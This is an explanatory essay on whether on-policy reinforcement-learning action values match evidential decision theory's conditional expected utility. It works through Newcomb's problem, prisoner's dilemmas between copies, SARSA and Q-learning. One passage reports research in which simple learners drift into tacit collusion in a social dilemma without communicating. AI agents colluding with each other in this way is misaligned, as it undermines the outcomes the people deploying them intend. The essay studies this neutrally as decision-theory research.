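# Do action values learned from an agent's own experience equal conditional expected utility?

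## The claim, and the terms needed to state it

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns how to act by trial and error. After each action it receives a number called a reward, and it shifts towards actions that have been followed by high rewards. Many such programs estimate how good each action is, in the simplest case by averaging the rewards that followed it in the program's own past. Evidential decision theory (EDT) is a philosophical theory of rational choice in general. It says that an agent should value an action by the utility it would expect if it learned that it was about to take that action. Utility is a numerical measure of how much the agent wants an outcome. Both procedures score an action by what tends to accompany it, which raises the question of whether they give the same score.

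Jessica Taylor, a decision theorist and former research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has argued that an "on-policy" learner's action values converge to conditional expected utility in the limit. Such a learner, she wrote, computes these values from the empirical history of its own policy, the rule by which it acts. She described them as "very similar" to E[utility | I take action A, my policy is π], the expected utility given that the agent takes action A and that its policy is π.

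The remark came out of a dispute about mathematicians. Taylor had argued that a mathematician who decides to publish a false theorem gains evidence that earlier mathematicians, who reason much as she does, made the same decision, and therefore that her own mathematical knowledge is unsound. A critic doubted that decision theory supports this sort of inference and asked Taylor what it means to condition on one's own choice. She answered that a programmer could easily build an agent similar to EDT, since on-policy learning is essentially that, and that this strongly suggests EDT is coherent. She acknowledged that such a learner is not strictly EDT, because it has no model of the world. The critic objected that conditioning on an unlikely action may amount to conditioning on an accident, and that her example of learners who cooperate because their actions always match was contrived.

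The claim is a remark from a conversation. It has no stated hypotheses, and "very similar" could mean many things. To test the claim, we need exact definitions of the two things it compares.

### What the learner estimates

At each moment the agent is in some state s and picks an action a. It then receives a reward r and passes to a new state. A policy, written π, is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state: π(a | s) = 0.9 means that the agent takes a nine times in ten when it is in s. The agent's aim is a large return, which is the sum of all the rewards still to come, with later rewards counting for less:

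return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ is at least 0 and less than 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives three steps later adds 0.729 to the return. With γ = 0, only the immediate reward counts. In the claim, the return takes the place of what a decision theorist calls "utility".

The standard mathematical setting is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a discount factor γ, and rules for the next state and the reward. The rules may involve chance, but they depend only on the agent's current state and action, not on earlier history or the agent's policy. An action therefore has the same consequences in a given state whether the agent takes it rarely or habitually. An MDP with a single state is called a bandit, after the "one-armed bandit" or slot machine. The agent in a bandit faces the same choice repeatedly, and γ is usually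 set to 0 so that each pull of a lever is treated as a separate problem.

The action value q_π(s,a) and the action-value estimate Q(s,a) have similar symbols but are different quantities. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) defines the action value as the expected discounted reward conditional on taking action a in state s while following policy π, with π also choosing every later action. This value is a fact about the agent's situation, whether or not anyone knows it. Q(s,a) is the learner's current estimate of that value. Suppose a learner that takes plain averages has pulled the left lever of a slot machine four times and received 1, 0, 1 and 1. Its Q for the left lever is 0.75. If the lever pays 1 with probability 0.6 and otherwise nothing, the action value is 0.6. The learner sees only the four rewards, and a "model-free" learner,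 the kind at issue here, does not try to work out the mechanism that produced them.

The remaining term, "on-policy", describes experience whose states, actions and rewards come from the same policy whose values the learner is estimating. Off-policy data come from one policy and are used to estimate the values of another. The difference matters because nearly every learner explores, meaning that it sometimes takes actions that currently look inferior in order to learn their values. For example, a robot walking along the edge of a canal might explore by stepping sideways at random one time in ten. Without correction, its record gives an on-policy estimate of the path's value for a robot that sometimes steps sideways, including the effect of occasional falls into the canal. An engineer might instead want to use the same record to estimate the path's value for a robot that has stopped exploring,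 which is an off-policy problem. In an ordinary bandit with γ = 0, the distinction doesn't affect the values, because an action's value doesn't depend on later choices.

### What the decision theorist computes

On the other side of the comparison stands a sum over possible states of the world. "State" has a wider sense here than in an MDP: it covers anything the agent may be uncertain about, including things it cannot observe. *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, a chapter of Wolfgang Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, gives the evidential expected utility of an act a as

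EU_e(a) = U(O₁)·Cr(S₁ | a) + … + U(Oₙ)·Cr(Sₙ | a)

where Oᵢ is the outcome of a in state Sᵢ, U is its utility, and Cr(Sᵢ | a) is the agent's credence, or degree of belief, in Sᵢ on the supposition that it does a. The chapter's example is a student who wonders whether to study for an exam. She is 90% confident of passing if she studies and 20% confident if she does not. Passing is worth 1 to her with study and 5 without, because study is no fun; failing is worth −8 with study and −2 without. Studying then scores 1 × 0.9 − 8 × 0.1 = 0.1, and not studying scores 5 × 0.2 − 2 × 0.8 = −0.6. She should study.

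Causal decision theory (CDT) has a formula that differs only in the credences:

EU_c(a) = U(O₁)·Cr(S₁) + … + U(Oₙ)·Cr(Sₙ)

The credences are now unconditional, so the states must be causally independent of the acts, meaning that nothing the agent does can influence which state obtains. "Will pass" does not qualify, because studying helps cause it. A causal decision theorist would instead define each state by both how the exam would go if the student studied and how it would go if the student didn't. If the student's 90% and 20% reflect only the effect of studying, both theories give the same advice, as they do in most everyday decisions. They disagree when an act is evidence for something it does not cause.

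According to the chapter, one attraction of EDT is that it needs no notion of cause, only conditional probabilities, which philosophers understand much better. This could lead someone to connect EDT with reinforcement learning, since a learner that averages the rewards after each action doesn't use a notion of cause either.

Cr(S | a) is a ratio with Cr(a) as its denominator, so it is undefined when the agent is certain that it will not do a. An earlier post by Taylor, *EDT solves 5 and 10 with conditional oracles*, starts from this problem. An agent convinced that it always takes a five-dollar bill can have arbitrary estimates of what would happen if it took a ten-dollar bill instead, and so never take the ten. In the post's idealised setting, the agent's conditional estimates become perfect as soon as it assigns any positive probability to taking the ten. Similarly, a learner has no average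 for a lever it has never pulled.

### Newcomb's problem and the copies' dilemma

Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb devised in 1960, is the standard case on which EDT and CDT disagree. An agent faces an opaque box and a transparent box containing £1,000. She may take the opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). The night before, a predictor with an excellent record examined her brain. He put £1,000,000 in the opaque box if he expected her to take only that box, and left it empty if he expected her to take both.

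| | Million in the opaque box | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box only | £1,000,000 | £0 |
| Take both boxes | £1,001,000 | £1,000 |

Suppose she is 95% confident that the prediction is correct, whichever choice she makes, and values money in proportion to its amount. Her evidential expected utility is 950,000 for one-boxing and 51,000 for two-boxing, so an agent who follows EDT takes one box. An agent who follows CDT takes both boxes whatever the probabilities, because her choice cannot alter what the predictor did last night, and taking both yields £1,000 more either way.

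Philosophers have argued about Newcomb's problem for over fifty years without agreement. One-boxers point out that, of the people who faced the choice before, those who took one box nearly always left with £1 million, and those who took both left with £1,000. Two-boxers reply that business-class passengers are also richer than economy passengers, but not because of their tickets. On their view, the one-boxers did well because the £1 million was already in the box, and they would have left with £1,000 more by taking both. The one-boxers' argument is particularly relevant to reinforcement learning because a model-free learner has only a record of choices and payoffs to learn from.

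Posing the problem to a learner requires specifying what the predictor predicts. In Bell and colleagues' version, he predicts the policy. Let p be the probability that the policy takes one box. The opaque box then contains 10 with probability p and nothing otherwise, and the transparent box always contains 5. One-boxing has an expected reward of 10p and two-boxing 10p + 5, so two-boxing is better by 5 under any given policy. But the expected reward of the whole policy, its policy value V(π), is p × 10p + (1 − p) × (10p + 5) = 5 + 5p, which is largest when p = 1 and the agent always takes one box. This bandit is not an MDP, because the reward depends on the policy as well as on the action. In the more usual version, the predictor foresees the action itself with some fixed accuracy, and the agent cannot escape prediction by randomising. Bell and colleagues observe that an ordinary MDP can represent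 that version.

The prisoner's dilemma is a version of the problem without a predictor. Two prisoners each decide whether to confess, and neither can influence the other's choice. The table shows one prisoner's sentence, with each year counting as −1.

| | Partner confesses | Partner stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| Confess | −5 | 0 |
| Stay silent | −8 | −1 |

Confessing is better in both columns, so an agent who follows CDT confesses. If the partner is similar enough that the prisoner is 80% confident they will choose alike, her evidential expected utility is −4 for confessing and −2.4 for silence, so an agent who follows EDT stays silent. With these prison terms, EDT switches from recommending confession to recommending silence when that confidence passes two thirds. If the partner is an exact copy, such as a second run of the same deterministic program, the chance of a mismatch is zero,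 so confessing yields −5 and silence yields −1. Copies that randomise share a policy, but one may confess while the other stays silent unless they also share their random numbers.

### Three questions in one claim

Taylor's two sentences run together three assertions, any of which could fail while the others held.

The learner and the evidential decision theorist use similar quantities, but the two are not the same by definition. The value q_π is a conditional expectation, and in a bandit its definition is almost identical to the expression in the claim, E[U | a, π], which can be called the fixed-policy conditional value. But the EDT formula above conditions on the act alone, and adding π may matter when a predictor or a copy responds to π. The probabilities also differ. The decision theorist uses degrees of belief, which an agent can have about a choice it will face only once, while the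 learner's averages are frequencies from choices it has already made.

The claim also relies on "the policy's own empirical history", and any actual history is finite. An estimate is unbiased if its average over all the histories that might have occurred equals the true value. An unbiased estimate can still be wrong in a single run by chance, as with the lever that paid three times in four. Bias is a concern because the learner chooses how often to try an action based on the rewards it has produced so far. A learner that gives up on a lever after two bad pulls will never collect the observations that might have corrected its estimate.

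Convergence means that the estimate approaches the conditional expectation as the history grows without end. An estimate can converge even if it is biased at every finite length, and an unbiased estimate may be an estimate of the wrong quantity. The claim is also written as though the policy π were fixed, but a learner changes its policy whenever its estimates change, so the early part of its history comes from policies it no longer follows. If the environment responds to the policy, the value being estimated changes too, and the process may never settle.

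The answers have practical consequences when other agents try to predict what a learner will do. Predicting what a trained system will do in Newcomb's problem requires knowing the action values it will have learned, because it has only a table of averages and no decision theory that it accepts. If it acts on its highest estimate, it should take one box and stay silent in a prisoner's dilemma with its copy if its values are those EDT prescribes, but take both boxes and confess if they are closer to CDT's.

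Bell and colleagues give a less exotic example. A self-driving car chooses at random each day between a careful and an aggressive style. Other drivers do not know which style it has chosen, so they treat it the same way on both kinds of day. The record presumably favours careful driving, because the accidents avoided outweigh the time lost. A manufacturer then sells many such cars, all careful. Other drivers learn that these cars give way and begin to cut in front of them, as human drivers have reportedly already done to timid autonomous vehicles. Journeys become much longer, and some of the safety gained by careful driving disappears. The drivers are now responding to the policy, whereas when the style was chosen at random they could respond only to what the car did in front of them.

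## Which conditional expectation does a history estimate?

Taylor's expression conditions on the policy and the EDT formula does not. In Newcomb's problem, this difference determines which action looks better. Two other quantities could also be called "the expected utility of one-boxing", and the four are not all equal.

### Four values for one choice

In the version from Bell and colleagues, the predictor responds to p, the policy's probability of one-boxing. The opaque box can contain 10, and the transparent one contains 5. Suppose an agent's policy has either p = 0.9 or p = 0.1, and the agent gives each possibility a credence of one half.

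If p = 0.9, the fixed-policy conditional value, E[U | a, π], is 9 for one-boxing and 14 for two-boxing. If p = 0.1, it is 1 for one-boxing and 6 for two-boxing. Once the policy is given, the action provides no further evidence about what the opaque box contains.

The mixture conditional value, E[U | a], treats the policy as uncertain, so the action is evidence about which policy the agent is running. One-boxing is nine times as likely under p = 0.9 as under p = 0.1, so an agent that one-boxes should raise its credence in p = 0.9 from 0.5 to 0.9. One-boxing is then worth 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 1 = 8.2. An agent that two-boxes should lower that credence to 0.1, which makes two-boxing worth 0.1 × 14 + 0.9 × 6 = 6.8.

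*Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (Everitt, Leike and Hutter, 2018) describes the general case using a hidden state s that may influence both the agent's action and its outcome. In this example, s is the agent's own policy, and the mixture value weights each possible policy by P(s | a), as EDT requires.

CDT weights an action's expected utility in each state s by the unconditional probability P(s). This gives the interventional value, E[U | do(a)], which is the expected utility if something outside the agent sets the action. An action set this way is no evidence about the policy, so the credence in each state stays at one half. One-boxing is therefore worth 0.5 × 9 + 0.5 × 1 = 5, and two-boxing is worth 0.5 × 14 + 0.5 × 6 = 10.

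The policy value V(π) includes the predictor's response to the policy, so it is 10 for always one-boxing and 5 for always two-boxing.

| Quantity | One-box | Two-box | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| E[U \| a, π] with p = 0.9 | 9 | 14 | two-box |
| E[U \| a, π] with p = 0.1 | 1 | 6 | two-box |
| E[U \| a], each policy equally likely | 8.2 | 6.8 | one-box |
| E[U \| do(a)], each policy equally likely | 5 | 10 | two-box |
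| V(π) for the policy that always takes a | 10 | 5 | one-box |

A causal graph, a diagram whose arrows run from causes to effects, helps show where the numbers come from. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, draw one for Newcomb's problem with a separate node for the agent's decision rule. One arrow runs from the rule to the decision, and another runs from the rule to the prediction through the predictor's own mechanism. Conditioning on the decision gives information about the rule and therefore about the prediction, which is how the one-boxer in the example reaches 8.2. Intervening on the decision cuts the arrow from rule to decision, so the decision no longer gives information about the rule. Intervening on the rule changes both the decision and the prediction, which gives V(π). Conditioning on both the decision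 and the rule has the same effect here as cutting the arrow, which is why the fixed-policy value and the interventional value both put two-boxing ahead by exactly 5.

The quantities also require different data. According to MacDermott and colleagues, one can estimate E[U | a] by watching similar agents face the problem and recording their actions and payoffs. Estimating the interventional value requires a randomised trial in which the experimenter assigns actions and the predictor cannot foresee the assignment. For the value of a policy, the experimenter has to assign whole decision rules at random. A reinforcement learner's record looks most like observational data, because the agent's own policy chose the actions and the predictor knew that policy. But all the agents in the record are the same learner at different times, and whether they count as one policy or many depends on how much the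 learner has changed.

Even "conditioning on the action" is ambiguous when an agent makes several choices in sequence. Everitt and colleagues find two natural ways to extend EDT to this case. The agent can treat either its next action alone or its whole planned course of action as evidence about the hidden state. The two coincide when only one choice remains, so the ambiguity doesn't arise in a bandit with γ = 0.

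Read literally, Taylor's formula does not give the EDT verdict in this version of Newcomb's problem, because the fixed-policy value favours two-boxing for every π. A learner's estimates can favour one-boxing only if its record mixes several policies or its sampled action is correlated with the payoff in a way π does not capture, as happens when copies share their random numbers.

### How uncertain about itself the agent must be

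The mixture value favoured one-boxing with credences split between 0.9 and 0.1. Other credences give other answers, and a short calculation shows where the line falls. Let m be the mean of the agent's credences about p, and Var(p) their variance, a measure of how spread out they are. By Bayes' rule, the agent's expectation of p after learning that it one-boxes is E[p²]/E[p], which equals m + Var(p)/m. After learning that it two-boxes, its expectation is m − Var(p)/(1 − m). The two conditional values are therefore

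E[U | one-box] = 10m + 10 Var(p)/m

E[U | two-box] = 5 + 10m − 10 Var(p)/(1 − m)

and the first minus the second is

10 · Var(p)/(m(1 − m)) − 5.

One-boxing has the higher value exactly when Var(p)/(m(1 − m)) is greater than 1/2.

That ratio can be called ρ. If one-boxing is coded as 1 and two-boxing as 0, the variance of the action is m(1 − m), and ρ is the share of that variance due to the agent's ignorance of its policy. The rest is due to the policy's own randomness. ρ is also the probability that the opaque box is full given one-boxing minus the probability that it is full given two-boxing. Under the rule, the agent therefore one-boxes if 10ρ is more than the 5 in the transparent box.

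| Credences about p | ρ | One-box | Two-box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain that p = 0.5 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| Uniform between 0 and 1 | 1/3 | 6.67 | 8.33 |
| Beta(0.5, 0.5) | 1/2 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| 0.9 or 0.1, equally likely | 0.64 | 8.2 | 6.8 |
| 0 or 1, equally likely | 1 | 10 | 5 |

An agent that has no idea what it tends to do, and so spreads its credence evenly over every p, should still two-box at these stakes. A Beta(0.5, 0.5) distribution, which is U-shaped and concentrates credence near 0 and 1, produces an exact tie. One-boxing is better only if the agent thinks its policy is close to deterministic but doesn't know which action it favours. The last row is the case philosophers usually assume. MacDermott and colleagues note that decision theorists by convention restrict agents to deterministic policies. Such an agent's policy can be inferred from a single action. So EDT's reputation as the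 one-boxing theory depends partly on a modelling convention, at least where the predictor sees only the policy.

The result also depends on the stakes. With £1,000 in the transparent box and a possible £1,000,000 in the opaque one, the threshold for ρ falls from 1/2 to 1/1,000, and the uniform agent one-boxes by a wide margin.

A similar rule applies to the prisoner's dilemma between copies that share a policy but randomise separately. Let p now be the probability of staying silent. With the prison terms used earlier, confessing saves a prisoner 1 year if her partner stays silent and 3 years if he confesses. If her choice is no evidence about his, it saves her 3 − 2m years on average. If his choice always mirrored hers, silence would save her 4 years. EDT recommends silence when ρ exceeds the first saving divided by the sum of the two, (3 − 2m)/(7 − 2m). At m = 1/2 this threshold is 1/3,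 which equals ρ for uniform credences. This agrees with the earlier result that EDT switches at two-thirds confidence in a matching choice, since two draws from a policy with a uniformly distributed p match two times in three. In a dilemma where each player can pay 1 to give the other 2, the threshold is 1/2, as in the Newcomb example.

These credences change as the agent learns about its policy from its own choices. If they follow a Beta(b, c) distribution, ρ equals 1/(b + c + 1), and each past choice that the agent remembers making under the same policy adds 1 to b or c. At stakes of 10 and 5, one remembered choice brings ρ below 1/2 for every Beta distribution. At the traditional stakes, an agent that starts from uniform credences should one-box until it has seen 997 of its own choices, when the two acts tie, and should two-box after that. If an agent was certain from the start that its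 policy was deterministic, it knows its whole policy after one remembered choice, so the other action gets probability zero and its conditional value is undefined. Everitt and colleagues rule this out by requiring the agent's model to give every action a positive probability, even though the policy in their framework is deterministic.

So if the policy never changes, the gap between the mixture value and the fixed-policy value closes as memories build up. An evidential decision theorist with a long record of her own behaviour and good reason to think she hasn't changed would compute values close to E[U | a, π], and would therefore two-box.

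### What a running average estimates

A learner usually does change, and its averages combine the results. Write π_t for the policy in episode t and r(a, π_t) for the expected reward of action a under that policy. Over T episodes the learner can expect to take a about Σ π_t(a) times and to collect a total of about Σ π_t(a) r(a, π_t) on those occasions. When it has taken the action many times, its running average is therefore close to

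Q(a) ≈ Σ π_t(a) r(a, π_t) / Σ π_t(a)

with both sums running over all T episodes. If the policy has been the same throughout, the probabilities cancel and r(a, π) remains, which is the fixed-policy value in Taylor's expression.

If the policy has changed, the formula gives a mixture conditional value. If one of the T episodes is picked at random, each has prior probability 1/T. Given that the learner took a in the chosen episode, Bayes' rule says the probability that it was episode t is π_t(a) divided by the sum of π_t(a) over all T episodes, which is episode t's weight in the formula. The average therefore equals E[U | a] for someone whose prior credences about the policy match how often each past policy appears in the record.

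Consider a learner that picks the action with the higher estimate nine times in ten and the other action one time in ten. It spends 500 episodes favouring one-boxing and 500 favouring two-boxing. In a typical record the numbers come out like this:

| Episodes | One-boxing: times taken | Average reward | Two-boxing: times taken | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 at p = 0.9 | 450 | 9 | 50 | 14 |
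| 500 at p = 0.1 | 50 | 1 | 450 | 6 |
| All 1,000 | 500 | 8.2 | 500 | 6.8 |

Two-boxing did better by 5 within each period, but one-boxing did better by 1.4 over the whole record. This reversal is an example of Simpson's paradox. It arises because the learner did most of its one-boxing while the opaque box was usually full, and most of its two-boxing while the box was usually empty. The figures match the mixture values for the agent that was unsure whether its p was 0.9 or 0.1, because the calculation is the same with frequencies in place of credences.

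Someone who knew which policy was in force in each episode could calculate the interventional values from the same record. They would average each action's results within each period and then weight the periods equally, which gives (9 + 1)/2 = 5 for one-boxing and (14 + 6)/2 = 10 for two-boxing. A learner that stores only one number per action can't do this because it hasn't kept the results from each period separate.

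The pooled average supports Taylor's comparison to some extent, because a simple learner with no model of the world arrives at E[U | a] and at the one-boxing verdict associated with EDT. But it corresponds to peculiar credences, those of an agent who knows it is somewhere in this record but has no idea where. An evidential decision theorist choosing in episode 1,001 would want to use her credences about her current policy. The learner's current policy is fully determined by two numbers in its memory, and if she could read them, she would get the fixed-policy values again. The learner one-boxes because its estimates combine present and past data, not because it is reasoning under uncertainty about itself.

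The reversal is also temporary. With averages of 8.2 and 6.8, the learner returns to p = 0.9. It now collects about 9 each time it one-boxes and about 14 the few times it two-boxes, so the two-boxing average climbs. If the counts follow their expected values, two-boxing catches up after roughly 1,950 more episodes, when both averages are near 8.8. The learner then switches to p = 0.1 and rewards fall. The two-boxing average drops faster because the learner is now two-boxing most of the time, so one-boxing regains the lead and the learner switches back. It keeps alternating, with about 83% of all episodes at p = 0.9 and one-boxing in about 76% of episodes overall. If fewer than about 17% of the episodes in the record had been at p = 0.9, two-boxing would have had the higher average and the learner would have kept favoring it. Always one-boxing is not stable in either case because it is not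 "ratifiable", meaning that two-boxing earns a higher reward under that policy.

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) reports an experiment with almost the same arithmetic. The learner plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous choice, which it cannot observe. Having cooperated in the last round adds 1 to the current reward, and cooperating now subtracts 1/2. Under a fixed probability p of cooperating, the expected reward is p − 1 for cooperation and p − 1/2 for defection. These are the Newcomb values divided by 10, minus 1, so cooperation again has the higher value only if ρ is above 1/2. The learner explored at a rate of 0.1 and had a discount factor of 0, so future rewards should not have affected its choices.

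The learner's estimate for defection would have been clearly higher if, whichever action it took now, it had been equally likely to have cooperated or defected in the previous round. But a learner that mostly repeats its previous action cooperates mainly after cooperating and defects mainly after defecting. In three of five runs, the two estimates stayed close and the learner went on cooperating 80–90% of the time. In the other two, its estimate for cooperation fell and it defected. Five runs is a small sample, and cooperation had no clear lead even in the three cooperative runs. Still, a near-tie is far from the fixed-policy values, where defection is better by 1/2 at every p.

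### Constant step sizes and stale estimates

Plain averages give every past reward for an action the same weight, however old it is. Many learners use a constant step size instead. In a bandit with γ = 0, the learner changes its estimate after taking action a and receiving reward r by the rule

Q(a) ← (1 − α) Q(a) + α r

where the step size α is a number between 0 and 1. The estimates for the other actions stay as they are. A plain average follows from the same rule if α is 1/n at the nth time the learner takes the action. With a constant α, recent rewards count for more, and a reward's weight shrinks by a factor of 1 − α each time the learner takes that action again.

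The shrinking depends on how often the learner takes the action, not on how much time has passed. With α = 0.05, a reward loses half its weight after about 13.5 further uses of the action. That takes 15 episodes for an action with probability 0.9 and 135 episodes for an action with probability 0.1. For a given sequence of policies, the expected weight on episode t in the estimate for a is

α π_t(a) × the product of (1 − α π_s(a)) over all later episodes s.

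The factor π_t(a) also appears in the plain average, but the product is new and differs between actions. With a plain average, the estimates for one-boxing and two-boxing are conditional values under the same prior over past policies, whereas a constant step size gives each action its own prior. The prior for a rarely chosen action puts more weight on older policies.

The difference can reverse the order of the estimates soon after a change of policy. Suppose a learner follows p = 0.9 until its estimates settle at 9 for one-boxing and 14 for two-boxing, then switches to p = 0.1. The two-boxing estimate falls quickly towards 6, while the one-boxing estimate falls slowly towards 1. After 50 episodes, the estimates average about 7.2 for one-boxing and 6.8 for two-boxing. No single prior over the two policies gives both figures, because the first corresponds to a credence of 28% in p = 0.9 and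 the second to a credence of 50%. If the learner kept to p = 0.1 regardless, one-boxing would look better from about the 33rd episode to the 88th, after which the estimates would return to the correct order. But a learner that acts on its estimates will switch back to one-boxing around the 33rd episode, and the old policy will then raise the one-boxing estimate back towards 9.

Banchio and Mantegazza (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, studied this mechanism in two learners playing against each other. Each player has two dollars and either keeps them or invests them in a shared pool. The pool grows by a factor g between 1 and 2, and the players split it equally whether or not they invested. If both invest, each ends up with 2g dollars. If only one does, the investor gets g and the other gets 2 + g. If neither does, each has 2. Keeping the money therefore earns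 more whatever the other player does. In simulations with α = 0.05 and an exploration rate of 0.1, the learners mostly kept their money when g was low. At higher g they invested much of the time, in irregular cycles, although neither remembered the other's moves and so could not reward or punish them.

The cycles occur because the estimates for the two actions reflect different periods. While both players invest, each learns what investing is worth when the other invests too. Occasional exploration also shows that keeping the money is worth more, and eventually one player switches and the other soon follows. Both now keep their money in nearly every round, so the estimate for keeping drops fast. They seldom invest, so the estimate for investing hardly moves and still reflects the period when both invested. Investing soon looks better, and both return to it. Banchio and Mantegazza describe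 how fast each estimate updates with an effective learning rate, equal to α times the probability of taking the action. In their simulations this is 0.0475 for the favoured action and 0.0025 for the other, a ratio of 19 to 1.

They also proved that, in a continuous-time approximation where both learners begin with the same estimates, both come to favour keeping their money if the exploration rate is at least 1 − √((2 − g)/g). At lower rates, some starting estimates still lead to this outcome, but others lead to a lasting mixture in which the players cooperate at least half the time. At g = 1.8 the critical rate is two thirds, whereas the simulations used 0.1.

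The effect disappears if every action's estimate updates at the same speed. Banchio and Mantegazza show that learners with such uniform rates avoid the cycles and learn to play only undominated actions, which in this game means keeping the money. In the Newcomb example, a learner can equalise the speeds by dividing the step size by the probability of the action it just took, so that rarer actions get larger updates. In expectation, the estimate for a then moves by α(r(a, π_t) − Q(a)) in every episode, so π_t(a) no longer affects the weights. Both estimates therefore give past policies the same weights, whichever actions the learner took. Each is an interventional value, with more weight on recent policies than on old ones. This correction makes the estimates noisier. With α = 0.05 and an action of probability 0.05, the corrected step size is 1, so each new reward replaces the old estimate.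 On average, the gap between the two estimates still settles at 5 in favour of two-boxing, whatever policies the learner has followed.

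## What Q-learning, SARSA and sample averages converge to when the environment is fixed

In an ordinary MDP, unlike the Newcomb bandit, an action's rewards and next states don't depend on the policy. If γ = 0, the fixed-policy, mixture and interventional values therefore all equal the action's mean reward, and a plain average of past rewards converges to it.

When γ is above 0, an action's return again depends on the policy, as it did for the robot beside the canal, because the policy determines the agent's later choices. Every estimate of that return therefore depends on an assumption about later behaviour, and the standard algorithms differ mainly in which assumption they use.

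### Four update rules

Each of the algorithms below stores one number for every pair of state and action. After taking action a in state s, it moves that number part of the way towards a target:

Q(s,a) ← (1 − α) Q(s,a) + α × target

This is the step-size rule from the bandit case, with a target in place of the immediate reward. In Monte Carlo averaging, the target is the whole return that followed the action, so the learner can't update until the episode ends.

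The other methods update after a single step, once the learner has received a reward r and observed the next state s′. They use the learner's current estimates for s′ in place of the rewards still to come. SARSA (state, action, reward, state, action), which Rummery and Niranjan introduced in 1994, uses the estimate for a′, the action the learner takes in s′. Expected SARSA averages the estimates for all the actions in s′, weighted by the policy's probabilities. Q-learning, which Watkins introduced in his 1989 doctoral thesis, uses the highest estimate in s′, whichever action the learner takes next.

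| Method | Target | Limit under a fixed policy π |
|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo | the observed return | q_π(s,a) |
| SARSA | r + γQ(s′,a′) | q_π(s,a) |
| Expected SARSA | r + γ Σ π(b \| s′) Q(s′,b), summed over actions b | q_π(s,a) |
| Q-learning | r + γ max Q(s′,b), the maximum over actions b | q*(s,a) |

q*(s,a) is the expected return of taking a in s and acting optimally from then on. Under the conditions given below, the estimates converge to these limits with probability 1. Monte Carlo averaging, SARSA and Expected SARSA converge to the quantity in Taylor's expression, the expected utility given the action and the learner's own policy. Q-learning converges to the expected utility given the action and an optimal policy, which differs from the learner's own policy unless the learner already acts optimally.

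### An action that is only good for a careful agent

Suppose an agent starts each episode by choosing between two actions. "Safe" gives a reward of 5 and ends the episode. "Near" gives no immediate reward and leads to a junction, where the right move gives 10 and the wrong move gives −100. At both the start and the junction, the agent explores by taking the action with the lower estimate one time in ten. Every episode ends within two steps, so we can set γ to 1.

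All four methods learn that the right move is worth 10 and the wrong move −100, but their estimates for "near" differ. Q-learning's target is the higher of the two junction estimates, so its estimate for "near" converges to 10. SARSA's target is 10 on nine visits in ten and −100 on the tenth, so its estimate converges to 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 = −1. Monte Carlo averaging and Expected SARSA also converge to −1. Q-learning therefore ranks "near" above "safe", and the other methods rank it below.

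These rankings affect how much reward the learners collect while they explore. The Q-learner chooses "near" nine times in ten and collects −0.4 per episode on average. A SARSA learner with the same exploration rate chooses "safe" nine times in ten and collects 4.4. But if an engineer plans to switch exploration off after training, 10 is the correct value for "near" and the Q-learner's ranking is the right one. In general, "near" is worth 10 − 110ε to an agent that makes the wrong move with probability ε, so it beats "safe" only if ε is below 1/22, or about 4.5%.

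*Convergence Results for Single-Step On-Policy Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms* (Singh, Jaakkola and colleagues, 2000) gives a similar example with much smaller stakes. In a deterministic MDP with three states and γ = 0.9, one action is worth 75.8 and its alternative 74.9 to an agent that never explores. If half the agent's moves are exploratory, the values drop to 58.6 and 58.8, and the alternative becomes the better choice.

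If an agent knows that it will make the wrong move one time in ten, EDT and CDT both give "near" a value of −1, as SARSA does. EDT gives this value because the agent's expectation of what follows includes its own likely mistakes, and CDT does because those mistakes are among the consequences of going near. Q-learning's value of 10 is the expected utility of the plan "go near and then make the right move", which an agent that keeps exploring carries out only nine times in ten. For that agent, 10 is therefore not the expected utility of "near" under either theory.

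Expected SARSA and SARSA have the same limit, but SARSA's estimates are noisier. Once the junction estimates are correct, Expected SARSA's target for "near" is always exactly −1, while SARSA's target has a standard deviation of 33. With a constant step size of 0.05, SARSA's estimate for "near" keeps fluctuating around −1 with a standard deviation of about 5.3, almost as large as the gap of 6 between "near" and "safe". Expected SARSA avoids this noise by using the policy's action probabilities, which the learner knows because it chooses the actions.

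### Why the estimates converge

Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, published the first full proof that Q-learning converges. Their theorem covers finite sets of states and actions, with a separate table entry for every pair. Rewards must be bounded, and the learner must try every action in every state infinitely often. For each pair, the step sizes at successive uses must satisfy

Σ αₙ = ∞ and Σ αₙ² < ∞.

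With probability 1, every entry Q(s,a) then tends to q*(s,a).

The usual explanation has two parts. One concerns what would happen if the learner could compute its targets exactly. Write R(s,a) for the expected reward and P(s′ | s,a) for the probability that the next state is s′. Given a table Q, the expected value of Q-learning's target is

(HQ)(s,a) = R(s,a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s,a) max Q(s′,b)

with the sum running over next states and the maximum over actions b. H is the Bellman operator, after the mathematician Richard Bellman. It turns one table into another, and q* is the only table that it leaves unchanged.

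H is also a contraction, meaning that it brings any two tables closer together. Suppose that two tables differ by at most d in every entry. Their highest entries for a given state differ by at most d, and so do the averages of those highest entries over the possible next states. Multiplying by γ reduces the difference to at most γd. Because H leaves q* unchanged, each application of H multiplies a table's largest error by at most γ. With γ = 0.9 and an initial error of 20, the error is below 2 after 22 applications. For SARSA and Expected SARSA under a fixed policy, an average weighted by π replaces the maximum, and the same argument works with q_π in place of q*.

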